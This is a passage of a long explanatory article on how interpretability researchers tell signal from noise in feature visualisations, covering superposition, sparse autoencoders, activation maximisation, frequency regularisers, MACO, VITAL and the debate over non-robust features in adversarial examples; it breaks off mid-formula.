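# How interpretability researchers separate signal from noise in visualisations of neural network features

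## What features are and how researchers picture them

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A network that labels photographs or predicts the next word of a text passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. Training adjusts the network's connections until its outputs are right, but nobody assigns meanings to these numbers, so researchers have to work out afterwards what they represent.

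Much of this work borrows from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from single cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey, opens with that experiment because researchers now study artificial networks in the same way, by looking for the inputs that make a given part respond most. The result is usually a picture, which is rarely free of noise.

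### Units, features and superposition

A *unit* is one neuron or channel of a network, and its *activation* is the value it takes on a given input. For example, a unit might have an activation of 0.2 on a photograph of a wall and 9.1 on a photograph of a football. A channel applies the same neuron at every position in the image, so its output is a map of numbers.

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curved edge, a wheel or Korean text. The network may represent it with a single unit or with a *direction*, meaning a fixed weighting of many units' activations. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) added a unit for black-and-white images to a unit for mosaics and got a direction corresponding to black-and-white mosaics. Researchers use the word "feature" more loosely than this definition suggests. In *Toy Models of Superposition*,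 Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions and could not settle on one.

Several of the image cases concern the same network, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert call it GoogLeNet, and Olah, Cammarata and colleagues call it InceptionV1 in *Zoom In* (2020). Both articles discuss unit 55 in its layer mixed4e.

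That unit is the standard example of a *polysemantic* unit, one that responds to several unrelated kinds of input, in this case cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues considered whether cats and cars might share some subtle property, but rejected the idea because images optimised to activate the unit show whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny bodywork as separate things. Language models also have polysemantic units. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

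One proposed cause is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the feature directions overlap. Olah and colleagues traced a case in Inception-V1, where one layer has a unit that detects cars, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several units that mainly detect dogs. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph, so later layers can usually still distinguish them. Elhage and colleagues deliberately produced superposition in a tiny network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each feature was rare, it kept all five, with their directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

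The two terms differ, though, because a unit can be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a network with a single on/off unit and four features that never occur together, each followed by a different word. If the unit fires for only one feature, the average error (the cross-entropy loss) is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the error falls to about 0.7, so training favours a polysemantic unit.

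### Four kinds of picture

*Dataset examples* are real inputs that researchers choose by how strongly they activate a unit or feature. For image classifiers, researchers usually display the nine photographs with the highest activations. Because the examples are real, they show what the unit responds to in use, and a researcher who also samples from the middle of the activation range can see its weaker responses. However, they don't show which part of an input caused the activation. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, if a unit activates strongly on a picture of a bird on a branch, a researcher can't tell from the photograph whether the bird or the branch was responsible. The top nine may also cover only one of several kinds of input that activate the unit.

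An *optimised image* typically begins as random pixels, which a program changes step by step to raise the activation. Everything that appears in the image helped raise the activation, so Olah and colleagues treat it as evidence of what causes the activation. But each run gives only one extreme example, and runs from different random starts often produce similar images. For a unit in the layer mixed5a, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had to add a term that made several images differ from one another before they could see that the unit responds to many kinds of ball. An optimised image also may not resemble anything the network will ever receive as input.

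A *saliency map* colours the parts of a single input by how much each one affects a chosen output or activation. If a map of the photograph of a bird on a branch highlighted only the bird, that would suggest the branch didn't matter. The map would not show whether the feathers, beak or outline mattered, and it would apply only to that photograph.

In large language models units that match one clean feature seem to be rare, so a picture of a unit there is mostly a picture of a mixture. The remedy that several later cases rely on is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set:

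activations ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, each f is how active that feature is on the current input, and b is a constant. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the sum of the f values, and the second penalty drives most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 units, using 8 billion samples of its activations, and looked most closely at 4,096 features. For each feature, they show passages of text that activate it at several strengths, the next words it makes more or less likely, and how the model's predictions change when they remove it.

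The passages alone can mislead. Bricken and colleagues explain that an autoencoder learns only from activations, so in principle it could pick up structure in the training text that is unrelated to what the network does. The effects on predictions are better evidence here because the autoencoder was not trained on them.

### Activation maximisation on two pixels

*Activation maximisation* is the procedure behind optimised images. Nguyen and colleagues write it as a search for the image x* with the highest score:

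x* = arg max over x of [ a(x) − R(x) ]

Here a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit, and R(x) is a *regulariser*, a penalty that steers the image away from patterns judged unnatural. No program can try every image, so the search improves one image in small steps. It repeatedly computes the gradient, which is how fast the score changes as each pixel gets brighter, and adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score. Training a network works in much the same way, but changes the connections instead of the images. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) sets out the same search and step, without the penalty.

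Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ on the left and x₂ on the right, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). An edge detector that responds to light on the left and dark on the right can be written as a(x) = x₁ − x₂. Its gradient is (1, −1) everywhere. The first run starts from plain grey and moves by a tenth of the gradient at each step. The second run does the same but subtracts a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels, R(x) = (x₁ − x₂)². With d = x₁ − x₂, the gradient of the score a(x) − R(x) is (1 − 2d, −1 + 2d), which shrinks as the edge sharpens.

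| Step | Pixels, no penalty | Activation | Pixels, with penalty | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.2 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.2 |
| 2 | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.4 | (0.66, 0.34) | 0.32 |
| 3 | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.6 | (0.696, 0.304) | 0.392 |
| Limit | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.5 |

Without the penalty, the optimisation reaches the sharpest possible edge after five steps, whereas the penalty makes it level off at half that contrast. The unit is the same in both runs and its activation is highest at (1, 0), so the softness of the second picture comes entirely from the penalty R.

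In this example the unpenalised picture is the more faithful one, but unpenalised pictures are less reliable for real images. A colour image of 227 by 227 pixels, the input size of one common classifier, has more than 150,000 numbers to adjust, and many combinations of them form patterns that no photograph contains but that still activate the unit strongly.

### Four things that researchers call noise

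*Artefacts of the optimisation* are the most conspicuous kind of noise. Nguyen and colleagues maximised the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, another ImageNet classifier, starting from random pixels and using no penalty. The network classified the result as a bell pepper, but a person sees only *high-frequency patterns*, meaning fine detail that changes sharply from one pixel to the next. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert attribute these patterns partly to the layers that shrink the image as it passes through the network, which create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, but they say they do not fully understand the problem.

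*Accidents of the sample* come from the data. If every bird in a collection happens to sit on a branch, the top nine photographs for a bird unit will all show branches. Researchers are more likely to find patterns that are due to chance when they look in more places. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. In the results, parts of the salmon's brain significantly predicted the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis had compared a great many spots in the brain without correcting for the number of comparisons.

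A method may also find *structure that it would find in a random network*. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a version of the salmon experiment with a copy of BERT, a language model from Google. This copy had random weights, so it had learned nothing. The experimenters fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and checked whether its activations tracked the sentiment of the review. Some did at p < 0.05, and a simple classifier could also recover some of the sentiment from the activations. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes this particular result. The correction does not help when an effect is well above chance but no bigger than in a random network. This can easily happen, because random weights scramble the words of a review without erasing them. To catch such cases, a researcher needs a *random baseline*, which is the same analysis run on something randomised.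 Such baselines take little compute, since twenty random draws are enough for a test to reach a p-value of 1/21, which is below 0.05.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that visualisations of random directions in GoogLeNet often look interpretable, though less often than visualisations of single units. A readable picture is therefore weak evidence that the direction it shows plays a special role in the network's computation.

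*Overlap between features* is a property of the network, so a better optimiser or a larger dataset would not remove it. Under superposition, when one feature is active, others whose directions partly coincide with it look slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues call this "noise" or "interference", and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) still uses their definition, in which two features interfere whenever their directions are not at right angles.

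Calling a pattern noise implies that it plays no part in how the network processes real inputs, which may be wrong. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) describes regularisation as a step of interpretation that comes before anyone looks at the picture, since the penalty already includes an assumption about what a natural image is. In *Iterative Tweaking and the Interpretation of Feature Visualization*, Crook (2021) writes of high-frequency "patterns" rather than "noise" because nobody had conclusively shown that they were absent from ordinary photographs. If they are present, a classifier might be using them. Smoothing them away before testing this removes the relevant evidence.

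### Exploratory and confirmatory work

Crook objects more broadly that researchers who make optimised images adjust the penalties and other settings as they go, and keep the changes that make the images easier to read. He compares this with a psychologist who tries one analysis after another until one gives a significant result. Such adjustment is harmless in *exploratory work*, which looks for hypotheses, but not in *confirmatory work*, which tests a hypothesis by a procedure fixed in advance. An image tuned until it looked like a ball is a good reason to suspect that the unit responds to balls, but it is poor evidence that units in general are intelligible, because the researcher discarded the unreadable versions.

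Crook's reading-group post argues by analogy and reports no experiment. Still, the analogy is fair to the practice as described by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, who acknowledge that researchers must impose some structure to get useful images. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar distinction when it exempts exploratory studies from its demands for random baselines and estimates of uncertainty.

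Olah and colleagues are more relaxed. They regard an optimised image and matching dataset examples, taken together, as "already quite a strong argument", and they note that the discovery of cells was also a qualitative result. The argument seems stronger if a researcher writes down a hypothesis from the optimised image before looking at dataset examples that could contradict it, because this is an informal test. Looking at both before thinking of a description that fits them is only exploration.

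Bricken and colleagues assess a proposed name for a feature by its *specificity*, how often the named property is present when the feature is active, and its *sensitivity*, how often the feature is active when the property is present. Suppose a unit is active on 100 photographs, 80 of them with cats, from a collection that contains 400 photographs of cats. As a cat detector, the unit has a specificity of 80 per cent and a sensitivity of 20 per cent. (Statisticians call this sense of specificity precision; in medicine, specificity is the share of healthy people whom a test clears.) Bricken and colleagues care more about specificity, because a polysemantic unit is also active for things unrelated to its name and so has low specificity. A sheet of top dataset examples gives a rough idea of specificity at the highest activations but no idea of sensitivity, because it leaves out the 320 cat photographs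 on which the unit was inactive.

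## Removing high-frequency patterns from images of GoogLeNet units

For *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert produced an optimised image for every channel of GoogLeNet. The main obstacle was high-frequency patterns, which researchers had been trying to remove since the first optimised images in 2009.

### What free optimisation produces

When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert followed the gradient without any constraint, they got an image full of fine patterns that made the chosen unit fire strongly, even when they carefully tuned the step size. Longer runs tended to bring out some of what the unit detects in photographs, but the fine patterns still dominated. These patterns seem closely related to *adversarial examples*, which are images altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a network misclassifies them.

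One suspected cause is the way the network's layers shrink the image. Suppose a layer applies a window three pixels wide to a row of pixels and moves it two pixels at a time, which is a *strided convolution*. The windows cover pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 7 and so on, so pixel 3 lies in two windows and pixel 4 in only one. If every weight is 1 and every output counts equally, the gradient along the row is 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on. Each optimisation step therefore brightens every second pixel twice as much as its neighbours, even if the image is blank. In two dimensions, this produces a checkerboard. *Pooling*, which often keeps only the largest value in each small block, has a similar effect because the other values receive no gradient.

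In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) suggest that the learned weights are a second cause. The first layer of their classifier, which is closely related to AlexNet, contains edge filters for coarse and fine detail. On ImageNet photographs, the five coarsest filters had an average activation of 90 and the five finest an average of 5.4. For both to influence a unit in the next layer equally, the fine filters need connections about 17 times as strong. These larger weights also multiply the gradient as it passes back through the connections, so a small change in fine detail raises the activation more than an equal change in coarse detail. Yosinski and colleagues call this explanation tentative because it assumes that a filter's average activation represents its whole range.

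The window explanation can't be complete. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) notes that the patterns appear less often in networks that resist adversarial examples. Training a network to resist these examples changes its weights but need not change its strides or pooling. Architecture still seems to matter. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), a study of optimised images for features of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, names convolutional blocks as a major source of high-frequency noise.

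### Penalties, blurring and jitter

The most direct remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. *Total variation* adds these differences up, ignoring their signs. For a row of four pixels:

TV(x) = |x₂ − x₁| + |x₃ − x₂| + |x₄ − x₃|

The row 0, 1, 0, 1 has three jumps of size 1, so its total variation is 3. The row 0, 0, 1, 1 has the same number of black and white pixels but only one jump, so its total variation is 1. Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 on the first row and 4 on the second. Without a penalty, the search picks the first row. Subtracting the total variation gives scores of 2 and 3, so the search picks the second. With half the penalty, the rows tie at 3.5, so the result depends on the weight the researcher gives the penalty.

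Blurring the image during the search has a similar effect. In the table below, the blur replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, and uses an end pixel's own value in place of its missing neighbour's.

| Row | Total variation | Row after one blur | Total variation after the blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 3 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1 | 1 |

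One blur nearly flattens the fine pattern, while the edge survives with a gentler slope. But both methods also weaken real edges. A plain grey row has no total variation, so an edge always has a higher penalty and survives only if it raises the unit's activation enough to make up the difference. Versions that square the differences, like the penalty in the two-pixel example, also penalise sharp edges more than soft ones. The sharp edge still has a penalty of 1, but the ramp 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 has a penalty of only ⅓. A bilateral filter, which blurs while preserving edges, reduces this problem slightly.

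Yosinski and colleagues alternated between a gradient step and a clean-up step. They tried four kinds of clean-up: shrinking all pixel values towards zero, blurring, blanking out the faintest pixels, and blanking out the pixels that contributed least to the activation. Their preferred settings used only the first two, with very slight shrinkage and a blur every fourth step. Researchers still use simple penalties of this kind. *SALVE* (2025), for example, combines total variation with a penalty on large pixel values to visualise the features of a sparse autoencoder.

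Another approach is to shift, rotate or resize the image slightly at random before every step. Consider a unit that adds up four pixels with the weights −1, 1, −1, 1. Its activation on the row 0, 1, 0, 1 is 2, but if the pattern moves by one pixel to become 1, 0, 1, 0, the activation falls to −2, so the average over the two positions is zero. An edge detector with the weights −1, −1, 1, 1 also has an activation of 2 on its preferred row, 0, 0, 1, 1, but if that edge moves by one pixel in either direction, the activation is still 1. Random shifts, known as *jitter*, therefore favour patterns that still activate the unit after they move. According to *Feature Visualization*, even small movements are very effective, especially when combined with a general method for reducing high frequencies.

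Jitter does not penalise sharpness as such, which is an advantage over blurring. But using it assumes that small movements of the image don't affect the unit's activation much. If a unit depended on fine stripes in an exact position, jitter would remove the stripes from its picture.

### The 2017 recipe

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert combined random movements with a change in what the search adjusts. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. In photographs the broad waves carry much more energy. The search therefore adjusts a list of wave strengths, z, and converts it into an image x by multiplying each strength by a scale w that is large for broad waves and small for fine ones:

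x = F⁻¹(w × z)

Here F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds up the waves to give pixels. Suppose there are only two waves, a broad one with a scale of 1 and a fine one with a scale of 0.1. Adding one unit of the broad wave to the image raises the activation by 1, and one unit of the fine wave raises it by 5. An ordinary gradient step on the pixels adds five times as much of the fine wave as of the broad one. In the new coordinates, the gradient is 1 for the broad wave and 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for the fine one. Converting the step back into pixels multiplies it by the scales again, so the image gains 1 unit of the broad wave and only 0.05 of the fine one.

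Colours need a similar correction, because the red, green and blue values in photographs tend to rise and fall together. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert measured these correlations in the training images and had the search adjust three mixtures of the colours that vary independently. They call this a *colour-decorrelated* space.

Unless they noted otherwise, they made their images by running 2,560 steps in this space with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each number it adjusts, at a learning rate of 0.05. At every step the program applied these operations in order:

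1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the edges.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Resize it by a factor chosen at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees chosen at random from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

For most images, the program maximised a whole channel instead of one neuron at one position. For output classes such as "dog", Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better pictures by maximising the raw score for the class than by maximising its probability. The usual explanation is that the program can raise the probability of "dog" just by lowering the scores of other classes, though they suggest that probabilities may simply be harder to optimise.

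They found that the new coordinates gave much better pictures sooner, but they could not tell whether the coordinates only speed up the search or also act as a regulariser. In principle, changing coordinates does not move the activation's peaks, so if there were only one peak, a long enough search on the pixels would reach the same image. But a neural network has many local peaks, and the coordinates can affect which one the search reaches.

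Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found some evidence for both explanations. Ordinary searches kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, so they may have been heading very slowly for the same images. But when the researchers turned off every other regulariser, the new coordinates still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns. These observations don't settle the question, because the two explanations differ only over where the searches end, and the ordinary search had not ended. In the two-wave example, the image after 100 steps contains 100 units of the broad wave and 5 of the fine one, and looks as if a penalty had removed the fine wave. After 2,000 steps it contains 100 units of each. Stopping early can therefore reduce fine patterns as a regulariser would, even though nothing in the objective penalises them.

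### Where the extra content comes from

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert place the remedies on a spectrum. At one end, optimisation without any constraint produces something like an adversarial example. Frequency penalties and random movements come next, followed by *learned priors*, which are models trained on real images to recognise or generate realistic ones. At the other end, researchers pick photographs from a dataset instead of optimising. Stronger constraints make the pictures more realistic, but also more likely to contain things that merely accompany what the unit detects.

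In a well-known example from *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) used one of their classifiers to generate images of dumbbells. They started from random noise and required the image to have some of the statistics of natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. Every dumbbell they obtained came with a muscular arm, and they suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

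The constraint was a weak rule about neighbouring pixels and contained no information about arms, so the arms must have come from the network, and presumably from its training photographs. The pictures therefore suggest that an arm raises the network's score for "dumbbell". The post does not test this, but a simple test would compare the scores for dumbbells on a bare floor, arms without dumbbells, and the two together.

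The same picture would have been ambiguous if it had been made with a learned prior. A common learned prior is a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image. The search adjusts the list, so every candidate looks realistic. But if the generator had also learned from photographs of people lifting weights, it might have added the arms itself. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert acknowledge that learned priors give the most photorealistic results, but warn that it may be unclear what came from the network being visualised and what came from the prior.

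A recent method of this kind, *DEXTER* (2025), adjusts a text prompt so that Stable Diffusion produces images that activate a chosen unit. This limits the search to what a prompt can express. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that searching for a prompt instead of an image loses information, and that the loss is worse for units inside a network, where the method may not work at all. Many of these units respond to textures or fragments that have no name, unlike a class such as "dumbbell". The paper also argues that hand-made regularisers may introduce outside biases, and proposes EnergyDPS to avoid both problems.

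### Fixing the frequencies with MACO

The 2017 recipe worked less well on later networks. When Fel and colleagues applied its Fourier coordinates to a *vision transformer*, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, the resulting images had much more energy in the high frequencies than ImageNet photographs do. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG. They suspect that in very deep networks the extra weight on broad waves is no longer enough, and fine patterns eventually appear.

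Their method, MACO, replaces the extra weight with a fixed limit. Each wave in an image has a *magnitude*, which is how strong it is, and a *phase*, which is where its crests fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a collection of natural images and lets the search adjust only the phases. In the four-pixel example, if the magnitudes of the row 0, 0, 1, 1 are fixed, the bright part can still move to give 0, 1, 1, 0. No choice of phases can produce 0, 1, 0, 1, because the finest wave has a magnitude of zero. Fel and colleagues left the phases free because experiments on human vision show that people recognise objects mainly by phase. Besides fixing the magnitudes, MACO only adds random noise and takes random crops, and it runs for 256 steps.

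Fel and colleagues compared 500 MACO images of ImageNet classes with images made by the 2017 method, for each of three networks. They showed the images to six other classifiers, which assigned between 48 and 97 per cent of the MACO images to the intended class, depending on the network and the classifier. For the 2017 method the range was 20 to 64 per cent. They also removed parts of each method in turn, using a vision transformer called FlexiViT:

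| Method | Class score | Distance from real images of the class | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 5.12 | 571.7 | 211.0 |
| MACO without transparency mask or crops | 8.18 | 680.1 | 299.2 |
| MACO also without noise | 11.7 | 707.3 | 324.5 |
| 2017 method | 3.22 | 673.3 | 259.0 |
| 2017 method without random movements | 12.4 | 735.9 | 312.5 |

The class score is the activation that the search is designed to raise. The third column gives the distance, measured inside the network, between a single picture and photographs of the class. FID compares the whole set of pictures with a set of real ones. On both measures, lower values mean more realistic pictures. The transparency mask only hides the parts of the picture that the search changed least.

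Within each method, removing the crops, noise or movements more than doubled the class score but made the pictures less realistic. This trade-off is less strict between methods. Full MACO beat the full 2017 method on all three measures, so a better constraint can apparently increase both realism and activation. MACO does better on realism partly because it copies one of the statistics of real images, so recognition by other classifiers is better evidence. Fel and colleagues also report a test in which MACO helped people predict a network's behaviour.

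The MACO paper acknowledges that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network well. If a network relies on a spurious pattern, an accurate picture of it may need frequencies that are rare in photographs, and MACO can't strengthen those frequencies.

### Matching real images with VITAL

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations produced by real photographs instead of maximising an activation. For an output class, it searches for an image that produces activations in the network's layers similar to those from 50 photographs of the class. For a unit inside the network, it uses small patches of photographs that activate the unit strongly.

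The comparison ignores where in the image activations occur. Suppose a channel has the values 0, 9, 1, 0 at four positions in a reference photograph and 9, 9, 0, 9 in the new image. VITAL sorts both lists from highest to lowest, giving 9, 1, 0, 0 and 9, 9, 9, 0, and penalises the squared differences between them. The new image has too many high values, so the search removes some of the repetitions. This counters a common fault of optimised images, in which the same eye or piece of fur appears all over the picture.

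References bring in incidental features of the sample, such as the grass behind many animals. To reduce this for inner units, Görgün and colleagues weight each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the target unit. When they also tried the weights on the output class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the picture concentrated on the cap. People would also want to see the stem, so Görgün and colleagues describe a trade-off between making pictures easy for people to interpret and keeping them faithful to the network.

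They tested the method on several networks. The table shows how often the network itself assigned a picture to the intended class, and how often CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, did so.

| Images | ResNet50, own accuracy | ResNet50, CLIP | ViT-L-32, own accuracy | ViT-L-32, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier coordinates | 21.3% | 6.7% | 17.0% | 10.3% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 24.9% | 17.5% |
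| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | – | – |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 89.6% | 56.0% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – | 65.8% |

DeepInversion, an earlier method, also uses feature statistics but can only visualise output classes. For the first row, Görgün and colleagues combined the Fourier coordinates with MACO's noise and crops instead of the original shifts, rotations and changes of size, so that row does not test the full 2017 method.

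They also compared pictures of 90 inner units with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. The pictures made with MACO or the Fourier coordinates were optimised for high activations, but the constraints on these older methods were so strong that, on average, the pictures activated the units less than the photographs did. A VITAL picture activated a unit more than a top photograph did about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for MACO.

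When Görgün and colleagues added 5, 10 and then 20 images from other classes to VITAL's reference images, CLIP's accuracy on the resulting pictures fell from 66.6 to 61.0, 56.2 and 47.3 per cent. The network being visualised had not changed, and its own accuracy on the pictures stayed above 99 per cent. Much of what makes a VITAL picture recognisable must therefore come from the choice of reference images.

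Even a picture that accurately shows what activates a feature most strongly may not show what the feature represents when it is typically active. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, the picture with the highest activation for one feature came from a stage of image generation at which that feature was active less often.

### Tuning until the pictures look intelligible

When Google announced *Feature Visualization*, it claimed that its researchers could now visualise what every neuron in GoogLeNet detects. An objection by Crook, published by Explainable Intelligent Systems, applies to claims like this. He argues that tuned pictures cannot show that units are intelligible, and that at best such a picture shows the most intelligible part of what a unit contributes.

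He describes the practice accurately. Yosinski and colleagues reviewed images from 300 random combinations of settings and kept four. They also chose readable examples for their main figures, though they published an image for every convolutional filter.

Settings also have a large effect on results. CLIP recognised 12.9 per cent of the MACO pictures that Görgün and colleagues made for ResNet50 at a resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, but 1.6 per cent at 1,024 by 1,024. Görgün and colleagues found the larger pictures easier to read, so a researcher who tuned by eye would have chosen a different resolution from one who tuned by CLIP.

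Whether the conclusion follows depends on how much the settings can add to a picture. The 2017 recipe has only a few settings, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used essentially the same ones for thousands of channels. Tuning them could make all the pictures smoother or more colourful, but it could not make one channel produce balls and another fur, because the recipe contains no information about which channel should show what. Those differences have to come from the network. This argument seems to be the best reply to Crook.

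Images that remained untidy after tuning support this view. The image for unit 55 in mixed4e still showed a mixture of cats and cars, and the dumbbell images still included arms, even though nobody was hoping to find them.

The reply explains why pictures of different units differ, but it does not show what share of units are intelligible, because a recipe tuned for readability may raise that share. Comparing groups visualised with the same recipe is safer. Random directions in GoogLeNet looked interpretable less often than single units did, and the recipe alone can't account for that difference, though it could still account for the high rate in both groups.

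The reply is also weaker for methods that use more outside information. A total variation penalty has one adjustable number, which is the same for every unit. Stable Diffusion contains a detailed model of what photographs look like, so it can add objects to a picture as well as smooth it. VITAL goes further in one respect, because it uses a different set of photographs for each unit. If one unit's photographs show balls and another's show fur, the pictures of the two units will differ partly because of the photographs, not just because of the network.

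Automatic scores do not remove the problem either. Choosing a method because CLIP recognises its pictures still means choosing it for readability, as judged by a model instead of a researcher. VITAL's test with the wrong photographs shows how much such a score can change while the network's own classifications stay almost the same.

Yosinski and colleagues suggest looking at pictures from all four of their settings together as a partial safeguard. For the class "gorilla", some settings bring out fine texture, some broad shapes and some only sparse outlines. A pattern that appears under all four is less likely to be an artefact of any one setting. But all four settings were chosen because they produced readable pictures, so for a confirmatory test, researchers would have to fix the settings in advance, draw units at random, and check their interpretations against photographs not used to make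 the pictures.

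## Patterns that looked like noise but that networks use

Researchers use blurring, penalties and jitter to remove fine patterns, on the assumption that the network does not use them on real inputs. A similar assumption proved wrong in two cases where researchers tested it. Image classifiers can learn to recognise photographs from patterns too faint for people to see, and the bright specks that spoil heat maps of vision transformers are part of how those networks process an image.

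### Training on perturbations alone

Many researchers regarded adversarial examples as aberrations caused by limited training data or by the huge number of possible images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the small changes that produce them, or *perturbations*, often alter *non-robust features*. These patterns help to predict an image's label, but a tiny change to the image can reverse them.

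For two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1, they define two quantities for a feature f:

usefulness = average of y · f(x)

robust usefulness = average of the lowest value of y · f(x + δ) over all allowed perturbations δ

A non-robust feature has clearly positive usefulness, but its robust usefulness is not positive. Suppose that 400 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.01 above average in every photograph of a cat and 0.01 below average in every photograph of a dog. Nobody would notice this pattern, but a network could learn to add up the 400 values. Changing each value by 0.02 turns the dog pattern into the cat pattern. The size of this perturbation, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is 0.02 × √400 = 0.4. If the values differed from the average by 0.5 instead of 0.01, people could see the pattern, and reversing it would take a perturbation of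 size 20.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are enough to learn from. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and limited perturbations to a size of 0.5. Spread evenly over an image, this changes each of its 3,072 values by less than 1 per cent of the range from black to white. The experiment had four steps:

1. Train a classifier on ordinary images.
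2. For each training image, choose a target class and find a perturbation that makes the classifier assign the image to it.
3. Replace the image's label with the target class.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the perturbed images and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like mislabelled photographs. Ilyas and colleagues chose the target classes at random or by a fixed rule, such as labelling every cat "deer" and every dog "frog". They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones.

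| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10 per cent accuracy. The last row is the strongest evidence, although its numbers are the lowest. Under the fixed rule, everything visible in a training image is paired with the wrong class, so a network that learned what cats look like would label a cat in the test set "deer". The new network could classify cats correctly only by learning from the perturbations on images labelled "cat".

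An adversarial example made for one network often fools another, perhaps because both have learned similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on images perturbed by the fixed rule. The kinds that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the first classifier's adversarial examples.

### Objections to the relabelling experiment

*Distill*, an online machine learning journal, invited other researchers to comment on the paper. Olah and Schubert, two of the three researchers behind *Feature Visualization*, organised the discussion. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were both sceptical at first, but that each independently replicated the relabelling experiment.

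Goh (2019) asked in *Robust Feature Leakage* whether faint traces of visible features could explain the result. In the cat and dog example, the visible feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation of size 0.5 can shift it by up to 0.05. If the labels are random, half the images labelled "cat" are cats and half are dogs, so the feature's average across them starts at 0 and can rise to 0.05, a small difference that a network could learn from. If the rule swaps the two classes, all the images labelled "cat" are dogs with a value of about −0.95, so the visible feature still indicates a dog.

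Goh trained a simple classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 images, using only ten features that he could prove were robust. It scored 23.5 per cent on ordinary photographs when the target classes were random, so visible features explain at least part of that result. With the fixed rule it scored 6.8 per cent, which is worse than guessing. He concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in the fixed-rule experiment.

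Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some perturbations contain nothing useful. He trained ten extra networks and looked for perturbations that fooled the original classifier f but left the ten others correct, by minimising

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

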